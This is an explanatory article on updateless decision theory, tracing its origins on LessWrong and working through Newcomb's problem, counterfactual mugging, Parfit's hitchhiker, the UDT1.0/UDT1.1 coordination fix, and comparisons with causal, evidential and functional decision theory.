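# Updateless decision theory: foundations, known failures and the limits of its approximations

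## What problem is updateless decision theory meant to solve?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it works out which plan looked best before it had learned anything about its own situation, then carries out that plan even if something it has since learned makes the plan look bad. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed the theory in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and most of its development since then has taken place in forum posts and technical reports. Its main rivals are two older theories from academic philosophy, causal and evidential decision theory. Agents that follow either of these revise their probabilities as evidence comes in, then pick the best act given that evidence. This seems reasonable in ordinary life, but in a small family of cases it leaves the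 agent predictably worse off than if it had kept to its original plan.

### Expected utility, priors and policies

All of these theories score options by expected utility. Utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, both use the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. In Schwarz's version, passing has a utility of 1 if she studied and 5 if she didn't, while failing has a utility of −8 if she studied and −2 if she didn't. She has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Studying therefore scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 ×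 (−2) = −0.6. Whether she passes or fails, she would prefer to have had the free time, but she should study because it makes her more likely to pass.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it starts from. Someone who thinks it rains on one day in five has a prior of 20% for rain today. Suppose she sees dark clouds, which in her experience come before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior for each possibility by the probability of the observation if that possibility is true, then rescales the results to add up to one. This gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for rain and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for no rain, so her probability of rain rises to 50%.

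A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, such as "take the umbrella if the sky is dark and leave it if the sky is clear." With two possible observations and two possible actions, the agent has four policies to choose from.

A predictor forecasts what someone will do and acts on the forecast, as a bank does when it lends only to people it expects to repay. The predictor in this literature's thought experiments, often called Omega, is honest and seldom or never wrong.

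### Newcomb's problem

Causal and evidential decision theory differ over which probabilities should go into the average. Under evidential decision theory (EDT) the agent picks the act that would be the best news to learn it had chosen:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, a is the act, and x is everything the agent has observed. Under causal decision theory (CDT) the agent picks the act that would bring about the best results:

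EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, do(a)) × U(o)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. It marks the act as an intervention, so anything the act does not cause keeps the probability it already had. Both formulas include the observations x, so both kinds of agent are updateful.

For the student, the two formulas agree, because studying is evidence of passing only because it causes passing. They give different answers in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

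| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Schwarz calculates the expected values for a predictor that is right 95% of the time. By the evidential formula, taking one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so the evidential agent takes one box. The causal agent takes both because it reasons that the money is already in place. Whatever probability q it gives to the million being there, one box is worth q × 1,000,000 and two boxes are worth exactly 1,000 more. With these prizes, an accuracy of just over 50.05% is enough to make the evidential agent take one box. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) contains the general result that for any predictor better than blind guessing, some prize is large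 enough to make the evidential agent do so.

Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without agreeing. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave rich. Two-boxers reply that those people were lucky that the predictor had filled the opaque box, and that their choice did not make them rich, just as business-class passengers are richer than others but not because of their seats. Schwarz adds the case of a friend who can see inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend would advise taking both boxes.

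Causal decision theorists can also concede, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the disposition will prompt a favourable prediction. They still consider it irrational to take one box when the time comes, so they may hold that it is rational to become a person who will act irrationally. UDT's defenders see this gap between the best disposition and the best act as the problem to fix. The gap is clearest in a case where evidential decision theory also fails.

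### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagined that Omega tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. Omega had decided beforehand to ask the agent for $100 if the coin landed tails. If it landed heads, Omega would give the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

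Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay. The agent learns of the game only after the toss, so it cannot bind itself by contract in advance. It will never meet Omega again, so it cannot benefit from a reputation for paying. Nesov also stipulated that the coin is deterministic, so the agent cannot justify paying on the grounds that versions of itself in other branches of a quantum universe collect the prize.

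Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gave the agent an opening balance of $100, which makes it easy to write down where each policy leads:

| Policy | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,100 | $0 | $5,050 |
| Refuse on tails | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Before the toss, the paying policy is better by $4,950. After the agent sees tails and updates, its probability for heads is zero, so the left-hand column no longer affects the calculation. Paying leaves it with nothing and refusing leaves it with $100. The causal agent refuses because paying causes nothing good. The evidential agent also refuses because it already knows how the coin fell, so learning that it had paid would tell it only that it had lost $100.

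As with Newcomb's problem, the predictor need not be perfect. Dai required only that a decision to pay make a prediction of payment more likely by a large enough margin. Evaluated from the prior, the policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.5 × $100 = $50, and each percentage point of margin adds an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50, so any margin above one percentage point favours paying.

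A reader of Nesov's post offered a more everyday version. A firm sells $100 lottery tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left, one of them the winner. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Most people would pay him, and the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. Other readers noticed that the parallel is loose. You have a social reason to pay Bob, because you will go on living next door to him, and nothing in the story makes his handing over a winning ticket depend on whether you would have paid for a losing one. Nesov's version removes the social reason and makes the dependence explicit, and many people are then no longer willing to pay.

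### Dynamic inconsistency

The LessWrong wiki's entry on UDT presents dynamic inconsistency as the fundamental problem that the theory addresses. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if, in some situations, it would strictly prefer to commit in advance to a different choice from the one it makes when the time comes. The entry's everyday example is a person who sets an alarm in the evening to get up early, then wants ten more minutes in bed when it rings. Behavioural economists often model such people as hyperbolic discounters, who may value $100 in a week as much as $200 in two weeks, but find $100 in a year far worse than $200 in a year and a week.

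The sleeper's problem is that the value she places on the outcomes changes as they approach, and a different way of discounting would fix it. In counterfactual mugging, the agent values money the same before and after the coin toss and makes no mistake about the probabilities. The only change is that it has learned how the coin landed.

Why does learning do no such harm in the case of the umbrella? From the prior, the value of a policy there is

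Σ P(x) × (expected utility, given x, of the action that the policy assigns to x)

with the sum running over the possible observations. What she does under a dark sky has no effect on how clear days turn out, so each term depends on one action alone. Maximising the terms one at a time, as an updateful agent does, also maximises the total. In counterfactual mugging the term for heads contains the $10,000, and whether the agent gets it depends on what it would do on tails. An agent that has seen tails maximises the tails term and ignores the effect of its choice on the other one. This is a cross-branch effect: what the agent does in one branch of the possibilities alters the outcome in another. A LessWrong contributor's explanation, *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), draws the boundary in the same place. A lone player who forgets nothing and faces only chance can safely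 update at every step. The method breaks down once something in the world responds to the player's strategy for a situation, whether or not that situation ever arises.

Dynamic inconsistency also arises in economics and statistics. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) studies researchers and policymakers who choose a rule for turning data into decisions, then want to depart from it once they see the data. It proposes a class of criteria that select a rule that is optimal in advance and remains optimal whatever data they observe. In counterfactual mugging, no such rule exists for an agent that maximises expected money, because the best policy in advance requires a payment that will look like a mistake once the coin lands tails.

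How early an agent must commit to paying depends on its decision theory. In the LessWrong account, Omega in effect copies the agent, for instance by scanning it for a simulation. A causal agent will commit to paying before the scan, because the commitment then causes the simulated agent to pay. Between the scan and the announcement of the result, it will refuse, because it can no longer influence the copy. An evidential agent will commit at any time until it learns how the coin fell, if it thinks its decision is correlated with the simulated agent's.

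Agents with this fault have reason to spend resources to restrict their own future choices. Nesov's example was a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it ever refuses Omega. Such agents may even pay to stay ignorant. Schwarz sets an exercise in which Newcomb's predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent hands over £100,000. An evidential agent pays, because if it saw the contents it would take both boxes whatever they were, and an agent that takes both can expect only £51,000. If it pays and then takes one box, it expects £850,000. Writers on artificial intelligence worry about the same fault because a program able to rewrite its own code would have an incentive to do so, and the LessWrong entry calls such self-modification inherently risky.

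Cross-branch effects can also arise without anyone like Omega. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a high or low card, which she may show to the other player, and she does better if that player thinks it is low. Showing a low card helps her, but if she always does so, refusing to show a card reveals that it is high. To keep a high card secret, she has to hide low cards too, which leaves her worse off when she draws one.

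### Parfit's hitchhiker

In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays never receives the reward. In a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the agent has already been predicted to pay, and has benefited from that prediction, by the time it decides whether to pay. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with numbers. A driver offers an agent dying in the desert a lift to the city, on condition that the agent withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000.

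Once in the city, the causal agent has nothing more to gain by paying. The evidential agent is already certain of its rescue, so learning that it was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. Both would therefore keep the money. Because both can foresee this in the desert, neither can truthfully promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. If the driver is 99% accurate about both payers and non-payers, the policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while the policy of keeping the money has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

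Many people who would refuse to pay Omega think that the hitchhiker should pay. Gratitude and promise-keeping may explain some of this. So may the fact that the hitchhiker at the cash machine is alive because the driver expected payment, whereas the agent facing Omega on tails has received nothing. But the updateful agent makes the same mistake in both cases. It treats what it has learned, the safe arrival or the tails, as settled, and leaves out of its calculation the branch in which its willingness to pay makes the difference.

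### Where the theory came from

Nesov posted counterfactual mugging on 19 March 2009, a month after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, had started LessWrong. At least one similar puzzle came earlier, among Joshua Von Korff's ideas, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had blogged about in 2007. On 20 July, Yudkowsky (2009) announced in *Timeless Decision Theory* an unpublished theory of his own that dealt with Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker. He thought it obvious that an agent should also pay in Nesov's case, but he had no general theory that implied this. He wanted the agent to decide "as if" it did not know how the coin had landed, but he could not say formally how one state of knowledge should govern a decision made in another.

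Dai's post appeared on 13 August. Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon, so he combined ideas from the forum with some new ones into an algorithm that does no explicit Bayesian updating. The first worked example was counterfactual mugging. The post did not yet call the theory "updateless decision theory", but Yudkowsky used that name six days later in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), crediting the theory to both Nesov and Dai.

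Dai had been approaching the idea from another direction for some years. The *Timeline of decision theory*, begun by Issa Rice, records a March 2006 email that Dai later described as an early form of UDT. In *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), Dai named ten problems, including Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma, uncertainty about mathematical facts, and how to decide anything if all possible worlds exist. The list does not include counterfactual mugging. Its first entry is Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what someone should believe on waking when she cannot tell which of several awakenings this is. In a comment under the later post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai gave anthropic reasoning, which concerns such questions about one's own place in the world, as the original reason for starting to think in an updateless direction.

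## How does the theory arrive at a decision?

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai described the agent as a decision algorithm with source code S. It receives an input X, a string of bits that encodes all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y, its decision. Dai then asked what follows if S, given X, returns Y rather than some other string Z.

### From input to output

The most direct consequences of choosing Y occur in programs that call S with the input X. These programs get Y back, which may change the rest of their run. Dai called these the computational consequences of Y. The choice also has logical consequences in programs that never call S but contain a routine whose output is logically related to that of S. Such a routine may have quite different code but always give the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output, or it may match S on some inputs and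 not on others. Omega's forecast can be such a routine, so the agent's output can bear on the forecast even if Omega does not run a copy of the agent.

Dai treated a universe as a program that contains S as a subroutine. The agent does not know which program describes its own universe, so it works with a list of them, P1, P2, P3, …. How each program runs depends on what S returns, and the complete record of a run is called an execution history. A utility function U gives a value to every combination E = ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where E1 is a history of P1, E2 a history of P2, and so on. If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in the others, it can express them as a prior probability for each program and a utility for each program's own history.

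The remaining part is what Dai called a "mathematical intuition". For each output Y, it supplies a probability for every combination of histories, on the supposition that S returns Y when it receives X. The agent needs probabilities here even when it knows the code of a world program, because it may be unable to work out everything that the code does. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the intuition as a function M and condensed the rule to

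EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

with the sum running over all combinations of histories. The agent computes this for every possible output and returns the one with the highest value. This is UDT1.0.

The agent uses the input X to identify which call to S it is answering, but not to rule out world programs and rescale the probabilities of the rest. X therefore has a smaller role than in causal or evidential decision theory. The agent may leave out programs that never call S with X and do not otherwise depend on S's output on X, but only because they add the same amount to the value of every option.

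### Counterfactual mugging as a program

In outline, Dai's world program for counterfactual mugging is:

```
world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin is tails and S("tails") is "pay":
        subtract 100 from balance
    if coin is heads and omega_forecast(S, "tails") is "pay":
        add 10,000 to balance
```

The agent gives equal weight to two runs of this program, one for each result of the toss. Suppose it receives the input "tails". The tails run calls S on that input, so the agent can see directly how each output changes its balance. The heads run never calls S, but it does call Omega's forecasting function. To value this run, the agent has to estimate what that function returns given each of the agent's possible outputs. If the agent's output affects the forecast strongly enough, paying has the higher expected value.

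UDT1.0 has no step that rules out the heads run when the input is "tails", so that run keeps its weight of one half.

### Why the theory still learns from experience

Dai's second example shows how an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, S receives the colours drawn so far and returns a probability p that the next ball is red. It scores log p if the ball is red and log(1 − p) if it is white, with logarithms to base 2, so a confident mistake lowers the score sharply. The world program takes a number that fixes the order of the draws, and the agent gives all 10! orders the same weight.

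Suppose the first two balls are red. This happens in 2/9 of the orders. Three red and five white balls remain, so the third ball is red in 3/8 of the orders that begin this way. The agent's output for the history "red, red" therefore contributes

2/9 × [3/8 × log p + 5/8 × log(1 − p)]

to its average score, and has no effect on the rest of the average. The expression is largest at p = 3/8. A Bayesian gets the same answer by discarding the other 7/9 of the orders and rescaling what is left, which amounts to dropping the factor of 2/9. That factor changes the height of the peak but not its position, so the updateless agent can leave it in. In general, the best output after any history is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left.

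Dai printed a sample run in which the agent's predictions start at 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375 and end with three zeros, once the red balls have run out. The total score is −7.98, and every other order gives the same total. The urn can produce 252 equally likely sequences of colours, so the probabilities the agent gives to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252, and log₂(1/252) is −7.98.

Dai mentioned that the agent could also find these predictions by brute force. It would generate many random functions from histories to predictions, calculate the average score of each, and look for the best. This search compares whole policies, whereas the algorithm in the same post picks one output for the one input it receives. Dai had assumed that choosing each output well would produce the best policy, which is true in the urn example.

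### The coordination failure

In February 2010, Dai reported a case in which it does not. Omega tells you that you have just been copied, that the copies are numbered 1 and 2, and that you are number 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

A UDT1.0 agent with the input "1" has to decide what its returning A would imply about the output of the same code on the input "2". If it implies that copy 2 also returns A, then by symmetry returning B implies that copy 2 returns B, and the agent expects $0 either way. If it implies that copy 2 returns B, then by symmetry returning B implies that copy 2 returns A, and the agent expects $10 either way. In that case it breaks the tie by some fixed rule and returns, say, A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also returns A, so they get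 nothing. If the copies could toss coins, they would differ half the time and average $5 each, which is half of what they could get.

People find the game easy. One reader of Dai's post solved it by matching 1 with A and 2 with B and guessing that a copy would think of the same pairing. Dai replied that the puzzle was whether an algorithm could win by considering logical correlations alone, not how a person might win.

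Another reader argued that UDT1.0 can win if it has the right mathematical intuition. Suppose that, on input "1", the intuition assigns probability 1 to copy 2 returning B whatever copy 1 does, and that, on input "2", it assigns probability 1 to copy 1 returning A. Copy 1 then expects $10 for A and nothing for B, copy 2 expects the reverse, and both forecasts come true. Nesov called this cheating, because adjusting the intuition to suit the problem can make the agent give any answer, right or wrong, whereas a mathematical intuition is supposed to be a general method that derives its probabilities from the world programs. The reader then offered a stronger result: if the intuition must assign only probabilities of 0 or 1, and must be correct about what follows from the option taken and what would have followed from the other, only two intuitions qualify, and both win the game. But copy 1 returns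 A under one and B under the other, and the game gives no reason to prefer either. Nesov doubted that an agent could justifiably be certain of something it had no way to infer.

### Choosing the policy first

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at the start. The agent goes through every policy it could have, works out the consequences of each one, and selects the best. Only then does it look up what that policy prescribes for the input it has received. In the copying game there are four policies:

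| Output for input 1 | Output for input 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best, and the agent takes whichever comes first in some fixed order, say the one that assigns A to 1 and B to 2. Both copies make the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. The tie is between complete plans, each of which gives the copies different actions, whereas UDT1.0 had to break a tie between single actions, so both copies chose the same one.

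In McAllister's notation, with π for a policy, the agent finds the π that maximises

EU(π) = Σ M(π, E) × U(E)

and then returns π(X). The intuition M no longer takes the input as an argument. It gives the probability of each combination of histories on the supposition that the agent follows π throughout. Since no input appears in the calculation, an agent that remembers the winning policy never has to compute another expected utility. All the work comes at the start, and it grows very quickly with the number of possible inputs.

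The repair relies on the copies having the same code and the same preferences, as readers of Dai's post pointed out. Numbers have an obvious order, but if Omega had labelled the copies with a spade and a club, two programs written by different people might sort the symbols differently, choose different tied policies and fail to coordinate, even though each had searched for the best plan. Dai concluded that there was less hope of agents with different preferences reaching good and fair outcomes by taking their logical correlations into account, since correlation had proved insufficient even for one agent dealing with itself.

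### A game among the agent's selves

The "multiselves" approach in game theory offers a way to describe what has gone wrong. It goes back to the mathematician Harold Kuhn in 1953 and treats a player who forgets things as a team. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) defines the team's members as separate instances of the player, each acting independently on the information it has. An updateless agent fits this description if we count a separate self for each observation it might make. All the selves share one payoff, the expected utility of their joint policy under the prior. Updateful selves would not share a payoff, because each would care only about the branch it was in.

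A policy is a Nash equilibrium of this game if no self can raise the payoff by changing its own action while the others keep to theirs. The best policy is always a Nash equilibrium, because if one self could raise the payoff alone, the policy would not be the best. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, date this result to the 1970s. However, a policy can be a Nash equilibrium and still be a poor one.

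The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a simple example. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The person also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

| | Takes $10 on tails | Takes $20 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes $10 on heads** | $10 | $0 |
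| **Takes $20 on heads** | $0 | $20 |

Asking for $20 both times is best, and UDT1.1 always does so. But asking for $10 both times is also an equilibrium, since a self that switched alone would get nothing. A UDT1.0 agent's prior determines which equilibrium it reaches. If a self treats the other self's choice as independent of its own, and gives probability q to the other asking for $20, it expects 20q from asking for $20 and 10(1 − q) from asking for $10. It will ask for $20 only if q is more than one third.

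There is no limit to how much can be lost by settling on a poor equilibrium. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study a game of the same form with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, and point out that replacing the 2 with any larger number leaves the equilibrium worth 1 in place. In practice, a large prize would also make the poor equilibrium easier to leave. With $1,000,000 in place of the $20, a self would try for the prize rather than take the $10 if it thought there was a chance of about one in 100,000 that the other self would do the same.

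The same trap appears if one writes the agent's expected payoff as a formula. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that finding the best policy for a forgetful player amounts to maximising a polynomial in the probabilities that its selves give to their actions. If the agent takes the $20 with probability p on heads and q on tails, the polynomial here is

20pq + 10(1 − p)(1 − q)

The value is 10 when p and q are both 0, and any small change to either or both lowers it. It reaches 20 on a separate peak, at p = q = 1. An agent that improves its policy only by small adjustments can therefore get stuck on the lower peak. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves that, for agents that act on their current observation alone, every policy that is best overall is also locally best at each observation. However, a policy can be locally best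 at every observation without being best overall.

In Dai's copying game, by contrast, matching choices are not an equilibrium. If both copies return A, either could win $10 for each of them by switching to B. The game is hard because it is symmetric. Emmons and colleagues give a close parallel with two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The shared payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If both taxis must follow the same rule and nothing tells them apart, the best rule is for each to toss its own coin, which yields 1.5 on average. This is an equilibrium because if one taxi tosses a coin, nothing the other does changes the average.

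Another of their examples shows that trying to coordinate can be a mistake. Ten robots earn 1 if all of them choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Any other combination earns nothing. If every robot tried for the larger reward by choosing b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one would choose b only 39% of the time, so they do better by all choosing a. If the robots were numbered, as Omega numbers the copies, they could follow the policy "b for robot 1 and c for everyone else". UDT1.1 would find this policy, but UDT1.0 has no reliable way to do so, even though it has the numbers too.

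### What the repair repairs

In the 2018 comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, forum contributors argued over two ways to describe the improvement from UDT1.0 to UDT1.1. The post observes that when all players have the same utility function, "everyone uses UDT" is an equilibrium that gives them the highest expected utility possible, and concludes that a player could adopt the theory unilaterally. A critic replied that players who each settle on an equilibrium by themselves may settle on a bad one, and that this is the weakness of UDT1.0, which UDT1.1 fixes by choosing among equilibria.

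The post argued against this, using two games to distinguish the ideas. In both, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two buttons.

- Both win $100 if both press button 1, both win $200 if both press button 2, and they win nothing if they press different buttons. This game has a good equilibrium and a worse one, yet the author held that UDT1.0 can solve it. Alice and Bob have the same input, so a single output settles what both of them do.
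- The experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Both win $500 if both obey, both win $100 if only one obeys, and they win nothing if neither does. The only equilibrium is to obey, so there is nothing to choose between, but the author held that UDT1.0 cannot solve this game.

The second verdict depends on a version of UDT1.0 that acts on what it can prove. A player told to press button 1 looks for a proof that the payoff is $500 if everyone given that instruction obeys. It can't find one if the other player has been told to press button 2, because the payoff then also depends on how that player responds to a different instruction. UDT1.1 looks for proofs about whole policies, and "always obey" provably wins $500. On this view, the change to UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable.

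The critic was considering an agent with a mathematical intuition, which assigns probabilities to statements the agent can't prove or disprove. Such an agent should obey anyway, because obeying gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, unless it thinks that its own obedience makes the other's less likely. The critic also doubted that UDT1.0 was safe in the first game. It succeeds there if it believes that the two players' choices are correlated, but the theory doesn't guarantee that belief. The post's author granted that the distinction might become less clear once probabilities replaced proofs, and said that nobody could tell until someone had formalised the intuition.

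Each description fits some of the cases. In Dai's copying game, UDT1.0 chooses a pair of actions that is not an equilibrium, while policy selection chooses a pair that is. In the wiki's game with the coin, UDT1.0 can end in an equilibrium worth $10 when another is worth $20, and policy selection chooses the better one. Policy selection fixes both problems by maximising over all the selves' actions together. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes the benefit as the ability to "hunt stag with itself", a reference to a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it.

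Another objection to the post was that UDT is not always the best choice for a player whose partners don't use it. The author accepted that a player might at most be justified in assuming that the others use UDT. This assumption is much safer within one agent, because its selves start with the same prior, utility function and code.

### What the algorithm takes as given

Dai describes how to combine several components, but not where to get them. The largest gap is the mathematical intuition. Dai called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem and assumed a subroutine that deals with it. McAllister noted that Dai did not explain how this subroutine works, and that the formalism does not specify how much of the world programs' source code the subroutine can access. Dai also described the use of expected utility as a placeholder until someone establishes the right way to act under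 mathematical uncertainty.

The intuition must also account for the agent's own behaviour. As *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, an agent must estimate what would happen under each of its possible actions before it knows which one it will take, because it uses those estimates to choose. It already knows something about itself, just as a person knows that she is unlikely to walk into a wall, and that knowledge affects its estimates.

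The agent must also use its intuition to find the copies and forecasts of its own code inside a world program, which is harder than the worked examples make it look. The examples mark the agent's place in the world with the letter S, as if someone had labelled it in advance. Dai later explained that S stands for the agent's full source code, which the agent is supposed to know through a standard programming trick that lets a program reproduce its own text.

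The utility function is another open problem. People care about things like health and company, but U assigns values to the execution histories of programs. Dai's argument that the algorithm will serve someone's preferences about the physical world holds only if those preferences are faithfully translated into U, and Dai offered no method for translating them.

Finally, somebody has to supply the list of world programs and their weights. Dai suggested that, by default, the list should cover every structure that exists in mathematics, because all of them might exist physically, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed. The agent would then choose how mathematics as a whole turns out, or at least the parts that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about. Dai acknowledged that this would require solving the problems of logical uncertainty and of translating preferences in their most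 general forms.

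## How does it differ from causal, evidential, timeless and functional decision theory?

Unlike an agent following causal or evidential decision theory, an agent running Dai's algorithm takes account of the logical consequences of its choice and evaluates its options using its prior, without updating on its observations. An agent could do either of these without the other. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, therefore sort decision theories into six types by what the agent counts as depending on its decision and whether it conditions on its observations.

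### What depends on a decision

Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, divide the facts that bear on an outcome into those causally downstream of the act and the rest, which they call upstream. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are upstream. When an agent considers an act A, the evidential formula weights an upstream fact K by P(K | A), while the causal formula weights it by P(K). This is the only difference between the two formulas.

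Functional decision theory (FDT), described in a 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, keeps the causal formula but changes what counts as downstream of a decision. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function, and everything that would differ if the function had a different output counts as downstream. A good predictor's forecast is upstream of the agent's hand reaching for a box but downstream of the function, because the predictor has worked out what the function returns. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and compare it to two sound calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both are adding 6288 and 1048, both will show 7336, although neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and changing one's colour would not change the other's. They had no general method for tracing subjunctive dependence and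 thought this was perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

The smoking lesion problem shows how evidential and logical connections differ. A lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. A functional agent smokes because the lesion is not a prediction of anyone's decision and would be there whatever the agent's decision function returned. Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless advise philosophers to drop the example. If evidential agents all abstain, smoking cannot be evidence of the lesion among them, and the story also requires an agent that does not know its own desires.

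### Decision rules as causes

MacDermott and colleagues draw each problem as a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects. A mechanised causal graph adds a second layer, in which every variable has a "mechanism" that fixes how it responds to its inputs. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, R. For an agent with a single decision to make, R is its policy. In Newcomb's problem, two routes lead from the rule to the payoff U:

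R → D → U

R → P → U

P is the prediction. It depends on R because the predictor studies how the agent decides.

An evidential agent conditions on D. Taking one box is evidence about R, and therefore about the prediction P, so the agent takes one box. A causal agent intervenes on D, which cuts the arrow from R to D. Its act then carries no information about P, so it takes both boxes. An agent that intervenes on R changes both D and P, so it takes one box.

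The six theories score an option as follows, where Obs stands for the agent's observations. In the functional column, an arrow in the graph may represent a logical or a physical dependence.

| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Updateful** | EDT: E[U ∣ D, Obs] | CDT: E[U ∣ do(D), Obs] | Updateful FDT: E[U ∣ do(D), Obs] |
| **Updateless** | Updateless EDT: E[U ∣ R] | Updateless CDT: E[U ∣ do(R)] | FDT and UDT: E[U ∣ do(R)] |

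### Why updatelessness takes two changes

The lower row replaces the upper row's D with R and removes the observations. A variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows why the agent needs both changes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing that it is full. The prediction does not depend on what the agent would do after seeing that the box is empty.

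In some versions, the predictor simply forecasts whether the agent will take one box. An agent that takes one box only when the million is missing would then falsify every forecast, so the predictor could not be reliable. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, excludes such agents by stipulation. MacDermott and colleagues instead have the predictor forecast what the agent would do given one particular observation, which makes it a forecast about the agent's rule.

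Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent whose policy is to take one box if it sees the million, and both boxes if it doesn't, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that always takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. But once an agent sees the million, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. Causal and evidential agents therefore take both, which means they usually find the second box empty.

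Suppose the agent chooses a rule but still conditions on what it sees. It knows that the box is full, so P is fixed and the path from R through P doesn't affect the comparison. The best rule is then to take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues remark that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a rule while still conditioning gives a different result from choosing an act.

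Suppose instead that the agent ignores what it sees but still chooses an act rather than a rule. By the causal formula, the act cannot change the probability that the million is there, so taking both boxes is again better by $1,000. This agent would also do badly in ordinary life. Someone deciding this way whether to take an umbrella would have to make the same choice under dark skies and clear ones. A rule avoids this problem because it can prescribe the umbrella for dark skies only. When the agent chooses a rule and also stops conditioning on what it sees, its choice can again affect the payoff through P, and it compares $990,010 with $11,000.

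In the formula in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the agent picks one action for the observation it has. It does this by setting the output of its decision function on that observation, which is one entry in the rule. If it observes something else, it intervenes on a different entry and leaves its probabilities unchanged, so the formula is not a halfway case. UDT1.0 works in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent compares whole policies, as in UDT1.1, and that the choice between versions matters only in certain problems with several agents.

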